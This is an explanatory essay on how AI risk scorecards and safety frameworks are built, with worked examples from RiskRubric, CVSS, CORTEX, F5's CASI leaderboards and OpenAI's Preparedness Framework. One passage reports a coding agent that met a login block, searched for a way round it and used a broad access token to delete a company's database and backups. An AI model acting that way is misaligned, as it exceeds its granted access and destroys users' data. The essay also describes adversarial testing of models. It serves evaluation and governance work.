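# Model scorecards for AI risk: how they are built and what they leave out

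## What a model scorecard is and how one is made

A model scorecard briefly summarises the risks of one AI model, using grades, levels or numbers, for people who will not read the full evaluation. Developers, nonprofit organisations and academic groups make them. Some scorecards give the whole model a single letter grade, while others, like OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, give each kind of danger its own level. Readers have to decide whether to release, buy, restrict or regulate a model, and the documentation behind such a decision can run to more than two hundred pages.

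Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and one recent model is an example of how the terms relate. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it shared the model, one flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

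Finding such flaws and writing the code to exploit them is a *capability*, meaning something the model can do when someone asks and equips it well, whether or not its developer normally allows it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of AI testing, calls the term poorly defined in the literature and distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A software maintainer can use this capability to repair a program, but a criminal can use it to break into a hospital network and lock up the patient records. That break-in is a *threat*, a way serious harm could come about. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a US standards reference, defines threats more broadly to include accidents and human error as well as attacks.

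A *safeguard* keeps a capability from causing harm. Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software, while it worked on filters to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in the model or its safeguards that would let the threat succeed: a phrasing that slips past the filter, say, or a partner's stolen password. (Security engineers use the same word for the flaws in ordinary software that Mythos Preview finds, which invites confusion. A model can be very good at finding vulnerabilities in that sense and have few of its own.)

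*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It can change even when a model's capability does not. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic opened three access tiers that let qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with less blocking. A test of hacking skill would give the same result before and after that change. The risk may well have changed, but the direction is hard to judge, since more defenders can now look for flaws and a thief has more accounts to steal. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise. Their results depend on the method, the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors, and hold only for a limited time.

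### From a threat to a grade

Making a scorecard starts with choosing risk areas, which are groups of related threats that share a score. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process among its members. Developers and outside experts work out who might do what with a model, write threat scenarios that trace how the harm would unfold, and design tests based on those scenarios.

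An outside group can also use risk areas that someone else has defined. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for its Systemic Risk Index, a public scorecard of 18 models that is unusually easy to follow because the team published its code and data. Its four areas come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. The index doesn't cover leaks of customer data, which may be a company's main worry. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023), written for corporate buyers and regulators, uses nine categories, including privacy, bias and compliance with the law, so its summary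 of the same model would look quite different.

Each area then needs tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models on it. In red teaming, people attack the model to find out where it fails. Emmerson and colleagues drew 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Researchers had written those benchmarks for their own purposes, mostly to measure something narrow, so the team linked each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to one of the four legal areas. It kept the benchmarks it thought gave the clearest evidence, but concedes that reasonable experts could choose differently.

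Developers have other options, which the Frontier Model Forum sorts by how close they come to the real threat. The easiest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is acceptable too. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model supplies a particular skill, such as laboratory competence, that experts think novices lack and would need to cause a catastrophe. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a mock version of the crucial steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

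Test conditions can affect a model's score. Emmerson and colleagues gave each model every item as published, but left those results out of the final score because a model may have memorised public test questions during training. They counted the answers to altered versions instead. Some alterations changed the wording, register or framing. Others embedded the harmful request in a simulated job, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to get the task done. A human rater compared a sample of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, so roughly one in six may have measured something else.

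Someone or something must also grade the answers. Multiple-choice items need only an answer key. For free text, the team had two language models apply the benchmark's marking scheme independently. Their verdicts agreed with those of human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, at 0.78 to 0.82 on kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This check carries some weight, since the two graders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models lead the resulting table. (One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers.)

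Whoever builds the scorecard then has to put the results on one scale. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change the outcome, uses a safety rate, the proportion of cases in which the model responded safely. A model that handles 45 of 50 cases safely has a rate of 90%, or 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. Because a high score is reassuring on a test of refusals but worrying on a test of hacking skill, one of those scales has to be reversed.

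*Aggregation* is the rule that turns many results into fewer. The plainest rule is the average. A worst-case score keeps only the model's weakest result on each item, across all the altered versions, and averages those. The Systemic Risk Index offers both, and it also lets users mix in how capable the model is. Write s for the safety score, c for the model's score on a general index of capability and w for a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. The formula is

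score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose s is 80 and c is 50. With w at 0, the score is 80, which reflects only how the model behaved. With w at 0.5, it drops to about 63. With w at 1, it is 50, and the model's behaviour no longer affects the score, so the least able model ranks as the safest. Two users with identical test results can therefore get different rankings, depending on how much they think raw ability should count against a model.

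The last step is to assign *grades*, which are bands on the scale. The index has fifteen, from F- to A+, and the published scores are consistent with equal bands of about 6.7 points. Any such system makes small differences look large near the boundaries between bands. For example, Anthropic's models got a B+ for their overall score of 73.5 but a B for their cyber offence score of 73.3.

The Systemic Risk Index assigns grades but attaches no duties to them. Developers link assessments to decisions through a *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks the company tracks and what it does about them. The framework sets *thresholds*, defined points at which a model moves to a higher level and the developer takes on a stated duty. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some frameworks list the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches a threshold. Others call for a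 second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place, and the developer bases its release decision on the result.

### Who reads the result

People use scorecards to make different kinds of decisions. A company's release committee decides whether to ship a model, delay it, add safeguards, or limit it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A security chief at a bank or a retailer chooses among finished models from several developers. Caleb Sima, who chairs an AI safety programme at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, launched a scorecard for this second kind of reader. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) states that reader's question as "Can I trust this model for my data and my customers?" Without a scorecard, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, developers under pressure default to whichever model is most popular or most powerful.

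Regulators must decide whether a company has met its obligations and whether to step in. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most consequential general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but Emmerson and colleagues note that it does not specify which technical tests count as evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks evaluations are currently more useful to regulators for exploring risks, or for investigating a particular model or company, than as a test that products must pass before sale. Its interviewees also said that poor results do not always change a company's decision to release a model. The public, including journalists who write about these systems, must decide which products to use and whose safety claims to believe.

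Sherman and Eisenberg argue that risk is the right common language for such varied readers. Managers already weigh bad outcomes against benefits, regulators write rules in terms of risk, and engineers can treat it as an expected value. That seems right, but the readers still need different measurements. The release committee has to know what the model can do with its safeguards off, because safeguards fail, while the security chief mostly deals with the model when they are on.

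### Model cards, system cards and ratings of companies

Several other documents have similar names. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a short description of a model's intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations. Sherman and Eisenberg find it too technical for many decision-makers and a poor fit for models with many purposes, where the worry is often a use nobody intended. It also has no standard way to report risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download and modify, proposes a supplementary "safety card". This is mostly a checklist, and benchmark numbers are optional. The boxes cover, for example, whether anyone repeated the safety tests after the model changed and whether the model refuses requests for suicide methods.

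A *system card* is the long document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted 122 pages in the card for two Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet, including about ten on safety evaluations and 36 on the most serious risks. By April 2026 the card for Claude Opus 4.7 ran to 232 pages, according to the blogger plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Scorecards draw on system cards, and the length of those cards is a large part of why a summary is useful.

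A scorecard can also grade the documents themselves. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives marks for what a developer discloses: 25% for safety evaluation, 20% for critical risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and 4% for measures that reduce risk. Because the marks are for disclosure, a developer could score highly by describing a dangerous model thoroughly.

Company ratings are the easiest to mistake for model scorecards because they look the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four indicators are models' results on safety benchmarks; others cover whistleblower protection, military contracts or support for regulation. Seven experts read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know, with no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute averages the experts'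 grades for each domain and then averages the domains. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3), and the French developer Mistral came last with an F. In an AFP report published by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

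The same nine companies appear in the Systemic Risk Index, which can pool the results of each company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both tables and Mistral is last in both, but the order in between differs a good deal. Elon Musk's xAI ranks third for the behaviour of its models and seventh, with a failing grade, for its conduct as a company. Meta ranks seventh for its models and fourth for its conduct. A buyer who read a company's grade as a grade for its models would underrate xAI's models and overrate Meta's.

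### Two models with the same average

Suppose a release committee or a security chief has to choose between two models. Each model has a score from 0 to 100 on each of three sets of tests, and higher is safer. The models and numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 90 | 70 |
| Biology | 85 | 72 |
| Manipulation | 40 | 73 |
| Average | 71.7 | 71.7 |

Both models would get a B on the Systemic Risk Index, though Model A did far worse than Model B on manipulation. A firm might reasonably prefer Model A for code review but should probably not use it for a chatbot meant for teenagers.

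People who make and study model scorecards disagree about what a decision-maker should see. Some favour one overall grade, which a reader can take in at once and compare across products. Some would give each risk area its own level and require the developer to act when a level crosses a threshold. Others would show the separate results side by side as a *profile*, without adding them into a total. Still others would replace the score with a *safety case*, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

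## The case for one overall grade

Supporters of a single grade point out that teams at a large company may use dozens of specialist models alongside general-purpose ones, and somebody has to approve each of them. Sima reports that security chiefs repeatedly told him that approvals piled up, engineers waited, and decisions about risk turned into guesswork. A security team in that position cannot read a full system card for every request.

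Without a grade, buyers may go by price as well as popularity. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, ranks models monthly in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. In March 2026, GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked second for capability, just behind Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored 37.56 out of 100 on F5's security index, compared with 96.61 for Opus. F5 Labs attributed GLM-5's growing popularity partly to price, since its entry-level plan offered about three times the usage of Anthropic's Claude Pro for roughly 55% of the cost. GLM-5 would have looked like a bargain to a buyer who compared only capability and price.

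An overall grade can leave out some of what matters about a model and still be useful, as long as it leads to better choices than a price list does. It also lets a company set one minimum for all its teams and record for auditors why it approved a model. F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026), written for chief information security officers, adds that written policy alone is a poor way to manage the risk as companies adopt more models and more AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

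### How RiskRubric grades a model

RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance announced in August 2025, puts this view into practice. At launch it covered more than 40 models, with monthly updates. Each model is tested on over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts, which testers write to make it misbehave. The assessment also covers the model card and other signs of risk. Readers get a one-page report card with a letter grade from A to F and a separate rating for each of six "pillars".

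Four of the pillars concern the model's behaviour. For reliability, testers repeat questions and measure how much the answers vary. The security tests check whether an attacker can override the model's instructions, and the privacy tests check whether the model asks for personal data or leaks data from its training. The safety tests test the model's filters for harmful content. The other two pillars, transparency and reputation, depend mostly on what the developer has published about the model's data, training and licence, and on how the model has fared over time. A model can therefore gain or lose marks without behaving any differently.

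In *RiskRubric*, Jim Reavis (2025), who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, describes indicators used as evidence within the pillars. One compares a model's answers with trusted references to find misinformation. For another, testers keep transcripts of cases where the model ignored its restrictions, so that a security team can read what happened and design a defence.

Neither Sima nor Reavis states how much each pillar counts towards the final letter. Reavis refers readers to a methodology white paper for how the indicators combine into composite scores. The weights matter a good deal because they determine how far a developer can make up for weaker test results with transparency and reputation. If the pillars counted equally, a model that scored 60 on each of the four behavioural pillars and 90 on both transparency and reputation would average 70, the same as a model that scored 70 on everything.

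The number of prompts also limits what the grade can show. If 20 of 200 adversarial prompts succeed, the observed failure rate is 10%, but the true rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%. If the 200 prompts are split among several pillars, the rate for each pillar is more uncertain. A small gap between two models may be due to chance.

In Reavis's own example of RiskRubric in use, a developer asks to put a new model into a customer chatbot. The security team checks whether the model meets its minimum ratings for reliability and privacy, then adds monitoring if transparency is low or stricter input checks if the model is easy to manipulate. These decisions all depend on pillar ratings. The overall letter grade might help the developer draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't help the team choose safeguards.

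The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the original single evaluator with several independent ones and publishing a confidence index with the ratings. It also adds a pillar for excessive agency, which means an AI system has more power to act than its job needs, and extends the assessments to agents and to the servers that connect models with outside tools. A confidence index would help with small samples, provided that buyers see it next to the letter grade.

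### Severity is not risk

Security teams are used to single scores because they have worked with one for software flaws since 2005. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international association of security teams called FIRST, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Some inputs describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complicated the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something first. Others describe the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

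Take the OpenBSD flaw from the previous section, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Suppose the attack is simple, works over the internet, and requires neither an account nor any action by a victim. Version 3.1 of CVSS converts each answer to a number and multiplies:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

A crash is a total loss of availability, worth 0.56, and in this case the attacker can neither read nor change any data:

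impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which falls in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). Anyone who gives the same answers gets the same score, and a reader who disagrees with the score can see which answer to dispute. RiskRubric's letter grade is harder to break down this way.

FIRST warns that the basic CVSS score measures severity, not risk. The OpenBSD flaw scores 7.5 both on a firewall that protects a hospital and on an unconnected spare laptop. To estimate the risk, an organisation has to know what the machine does, what else protects it and whether criminals are exploiting the flaw. CVSS has optional inputs for some of this, but people usually share the basic score. Organisations misuse it often enough that *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites a published critique of using CVSS as a stand-in for organisational risk.

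The same gap exists for AI models. F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026) describes how, in late April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, along with its backups. The agent had run into a login problem, searched the code for a way round it and found an access token that permitted any operation, including deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, by the founder's account, and the most recent usable backup was three months old. About four weeks earlier, F5 Labs had given Opus 4.6 a security score of 96.71, the third highest on its table. That score measured resistance to manipulation, so it didn't cover a failure like this one, in which nobody had manipulated the model.

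F5's *The authority trap* (2026) sensibly concludes that the damage a model can do depends on what the surrounding system allows it to do. The people who publish a model's grade don't know whether a buyer will let it draft emails or administer a database. The grade can describe the model's weaknesses, but the buyer has to assess the rest of the risk.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is trying to include some of this context in the score. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adjusts it for features of AI agents, such as how much they do without human approval and which tools they can use. Under this system, a flaw in an agent with access to a company's database should score higher than the same flaw in a chatbot that can only write text.

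### CORTEX, worked through

To build CORTEX, Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 reported failures of AI systems into 29 groups, such as leaks of personal data, discriminatory outcomes and training on poisoned data. The framework scores each group in five layers.

The first layer combines likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale up to 5. Likelihood comes from how often the failure appears in a public database of AI incidents. Impact reflects the type of harm, who is exposed to it and which laws it might break. A curve then turns the product of the two into a number between 0 and 1:

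U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Here k controls how steeply the curve rises. The published scores fit a k of 0.12. The next three layers add five modifiers, also between 0 and 1. C is the sensitivity of the setting (higher for children or patients), G the level of regulation, T the technical exposure, E the openness of the deployment to the public and R the risk that remains after safeguards. With the default weights, the score is

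0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

For leaks of personal data from a public chatbot, for example, the paper gives a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, so L × I is 20 and U is 0.909. Multiplying U by its weight of 0.35 adds 0.318 to the score. The paper's values for a general-purpose chatbot are C = 0.70, G = 0.75, T = 0.60, E = 0.70 and R = 0.60. After weighting, these add 0.105, 0.1125, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, for a total of 0.4375. The final score is 0.756.

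With the paper's default modifiers, the score for the same failure drops to 0.676 in an internal research model and rises to 0.881 in a hospital diagnostic assistant. This is an advantage over a severity score alone, because the overall score also depends on where the system is used.

The fifth layer deals with uncertainty. A computer recalculates the score 10,000 times, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way, and reports the middle of the results, a high-end figure and the spread. This shows how much small errors in the inputs affect the score. It can't show whether the assessor's original values were wrong, because all the variations are centred on them.

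The formula adds the modifiers to U, so they count even when the failure never happens. The paper assigns zero likelihood to two of its groups, including excessive trust caused by an interface's design. If risk combines likelihood and severity, both groups should score zero or close to it, but each scores 0.438. The most serious group, discriminatory outcomes, has the maximum likelihood and impact and scores 0.770, so scores for a public chatbot span only a third of the scale.

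The curve makes the most dangerous combinations stand out less, although Muhammad and colleagues say it does the opposite. U rises by 0.451 when L × I goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.041 when it goes from 20 to 25. The scores for serious problems therefore bunch together, which makes it harder to decide which to fix first.

The treatment of regulation is also questionable. G rises with the amount of oversight, on the reasoning that the law regulates high-risk uses more heavily. But the paper also assigns a high G to organisations whose AI management is externally audited. A company that submits to an audit can therefore raise its own risk score, unless the audit leads it to lower R enough to compensate.

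The inputs involve more judgement than the three decimal places suggest. Under the paper's stated rule, a group in the top quarter for reported incidents should get a likelihood of 5, but leaks of personal data, which rank fourth of 29 with 35 incidents, get a 4. The counts in the table add up to 624, about half the incidents the researchers say they sorted. Incident reports are also an uncertain guide to likelihood, because journalists notice some failures more than others and new dangers have no record.

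A more basic limitation for a buyer is that CORTEX's published scores describe types of failure in a type of deployment and don't come from testing models. Two competing chatbots would get identical scores unless an assessor had separate evidence on each and changed the inputs. The framework could help a company decide which failures to guard against after it has picked a model, but it is much less useful for choosing one.

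### A score that moved for everyone at once

F5's Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) tests individual models, and F5 Labs publishes the results every month. Readers can therefore check whether a single score remains stable long enough to be useful.

CASI measures how well a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output or break its rules. According to F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*, a simple count of successful attacks would be misleading, because some are trivial and others take great skill. The index therefore accounts for each attack's complexity and for the least effort and computing power needed to defeat the model. The article gives no formula or weights. A second index, the Agentic Resistance Score, uses teams of automated attackers that adapt over many steps.

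F5 has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI Guardrails, which filters what goes into and comes out of a model, and AI Red Team, the testing service that supplies the leaderboards. A low score gives a reader a reason to buy both. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but outsiders cannot recalculate them without a formula.

GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, scored 91.49 on F5's tests in May 2026, 74.73 in June, 76.08 in July and 91.68 in August. A company that required a score of at least 90 would have approved it in May, rejected it for two months and then approved it again. Either OpenAI changed the model, or F5 changed the tests or how it scores them.

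The other models on the table help to narrow this down. Four models made the top ten in all four months.

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

All four models fell in June and rose in August. They come from Anthropic, Alibaba and OpenAI. If changes to the models caused this, the three companies must have weakened their safeguards in the same month and restored them two months later.

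Models lower down moved even further. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the commentary on the July results, puts xAI's Grok 4.3 at 16.25 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 46.58. A month later, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) puts them at 70.28 and 74.65. GLM-5.2 is especially informative because anyone can download it. Z.ai can release a new version but, as F5 Labs notes, it can't alter the copies people already have. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, another downloadable model, rose from 83.68 to 94.65. A company that hosts such a model could put a filter in front of it, but so many are unlikely to have done so in the same month.

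F5 changed the test set. It added a new type of attack to its standard suite in June and another in July, and it says its library grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month. Harder tests could well explain the drop in June, but they can't explain the rise in August unless F5 also retired some attacks or altered the scoring. The evidence points to a change on F5's side but doesn't show which kind.

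F5 said in February 2026 that its monthly articles would explain notable changes in the scores. The commentary for June, July and August does not explain the general fall and recovery, and mostly describes the shifts as if the models had changed. For example, F5 Labs wrote in June that OpenAI's smaller models had lost much of their standing, and in July that GPT-5.4 Nano had "improved modestly".

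F5's general explanation for unstable scores, given in *The authority trap* (August 13), is that developers can change a model's standing instructions, filters and other safety controls without changing its name. This accounts better for cases where one model's score moves and other models' scores don't. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff*, from May 2026, reports that the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview moved by 55.7 points over the period it covers, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moved by 1.6. F5 Labs advises buyers to treat a score above 90 differently when it belongs to a dated release with several months of results. This is good advice for catching silent updates, but it doesn't protect buyers against changes in the test.

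Other results also support the view that the measure changed. GPT-5.4 Nano's Agentic Resistance Score slipped from 88.22 in July to 87.48 in August, while its CASI score rose by more than 15 points. If OpenAI had made the model much harder to manipulate, both scores might have improved, though the two indexes use different attacks. F5's general performance figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell from 41.7% in January to 23.7% in August, and it is hard to believe that the model lost almost half its ability.

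The rankings were steadier than the scores. GPT-5.4 Nano placed sixth in May, seventh in June, ninth in July and eighth in August. It is missing from the top ten in a later, undated edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where the tenth-place model scored 89.15. The scores were fairly reliable for comparing several models in the same month, but not for checking a model against the company's fixed minimum of 90. This fits F5's description of its indexes as comparative measures, not permanent safety certifications.

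The order of the models also has some independent support. In July, F5 Labs described research in which a single new attack method succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models from nine developers. Anthropic's models, which lead the CASI table, were the most resistant as a group. F5 Labs takes this as evidence that its score measures something real, and it probably does. But the method still worked 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in that research, which had a CASI score of 92.54 in the same month. A buyer would be badly mistaken to think that score means the model stops about 93% of attacks.

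F5 Labs also combines CASI with other numbers for buyers' convenience. One result is a "risk-to-performance ratio", whose ten August figures all fit a weighted average of 60% security and 40% performance. Claude Opus 5 gets 0.79 on this measure and Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 0.68, although Haiku has the higher security score. F5's figure counts capability in a model's favour, whereas the slider in the Systemic Risk Index lets users count it against the model. Both choices are defensible for different readers, but someone who saw only the final numbers would not know that the two scorecards can treat capability in opposite ways.

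Another figure, the cost of security, relates the price of using a model to its CASI score. In June F5 Labs interpreted it as the effort a model puts into staying within its limits, and reported that high costs go with low security. Dividing by the security score would produce that pattern automatically. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had a CASI score of 9.18 and a cost of 87.15, while the version without reasoning had a score of 51.95 and a cost of 15.40. Multiplying each cost by its score as a fraction of 100 gives 8.0 for both, so the underlying price was the same and the whole difference in "cost" came from the score. F5's own analysts can misread a composite that F5 designed, so an executive with five minutes will not find it easy to interpret.

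### What Models A and B would get

With one overall grade, the two invented models from the previous section both get a B. A scorecard like RiskRubric would print the separate ratings next to the letter, so a careful reader could still find Model A's 40 for manipulation. Somebody who sorts a list of models by letter and takes the first few would miss it. Scoring each model by its weakest area would separate the two, though that rule has its own drawbacks.

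Changing the weights would also separate the two models. If cyber counts for half and the other two areas for a quarter each, Model A scores 76.3 and moves up to a B+ on the bands of the Systemic Risk Index, while Model B scores 71.3. If manipulation counts for half instead, Model A falls to 63.8, a B−, while Model B scores 72.0 and keeps its B. Buyers with different uses could reasonably want different weights, but a public scorecard with one overall grade can use only one set.

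## The case for a level in each risk area, tied to a rule

An average lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one in another, however the areas are weighted. That may be acceptable for reliability and transparency, but it makes little sense for weapons, because being bad at hacking doesn't make a model any less dangerous if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

Several developers of the most capable models therefore use their safety frameworks to assign each risk area its own level, and each level carries duties. They set the rule before any particular launch depends on it, so the committee doesn't have to argue from scratch about whether test results justify a delay, and outsiders can compare what the company did with what it promised. On this view, a level is worth reporting only if it leads to action.

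### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, released in December 2023, is a simple example of this approach. It dealt only with catastrophes, by which OpenAI meant hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. It covered four risk areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Each had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

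The persuasion scale is the easiest to follow. A Low model could write text about as convincing as a poor article. A Medium model could match ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI called its levels speculative, and few of the definitions contained a number. One exception was in cybersecurity, where a model might reach Medium by more than doubling attackers' speed on key tasks.

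OpenAI planned to score every area twice. For the first score, testers would take a version of the model without safeguards, train it further for the relevant kind of misuse, and see how much harm it could do at worst. For the second, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored High or below. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI also had to protect it more strongly against theft.

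A model's score in a single area was enough to trigger these duties, whatever it scored in the others. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so waiting for risk to rise in all of them would be less safe. In one of its worked examples, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium, and protects the model from theft by foreign disinformation groups.

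The sample scorecard, which used made-up results, had a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had thought to test for. It rated them Low. It is hard to see what evidence could support that rating.

### Two thresholds instead of four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version in April 2025 and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in running the framework, which is a good reason if levels are meant to trigger something. High now means a model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical means it could open a route with no precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

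| Risk area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
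| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or keeps up progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A High rating in any of the three areas requires security controls against theft, but the other duties differ by area. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model misbehaving, and these must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that level.

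OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks. It now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI deals with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

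OpenAI also abandoned the second score, which came from rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model, and called that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question on a hacking test will score zero, but that score is little evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company now writes a Capabilities Report, its new name for the scorecard, and a separate Safeguards Report that covers how well each protection works and what risk remains. This is probably better evidence for people inside the company, but it makes the level less useful to outside readers, because the level now describes only what the model can do. A security chief who sees "Critical" next to a product cannot tell how dangerous the product is with its safeguards on.

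### How OpenAI assigns a level

First, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group approves a description of how a particular harm could come about. Testers then estimate how much the model could help a capable attacker. They use the model's most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, the testers should also train it further, since an attacker could do the same.

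OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided beforehand what result on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests, for example, cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on how to fix problems in the laboratory. Staff then send the Safety Advisory Group the Capabilities Report, which contains the results and anything that might make them misleading.

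The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as attacks on the model by specialists, laboratory experiments with volunteers, or tests by an outside organisation. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no test result decides the outcome by itself. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

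If the model has crossed a threshold, the group examines the Safeguards Report and recommends release, further tests, or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The cyber level in 2026

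In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, taking on the duties of that level before it was sure the model had reached it. It has since protected its models in layers, by training them to refuse, running filters that look for dangerous requests, and investigating suspicious use afterwards. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also rated High.

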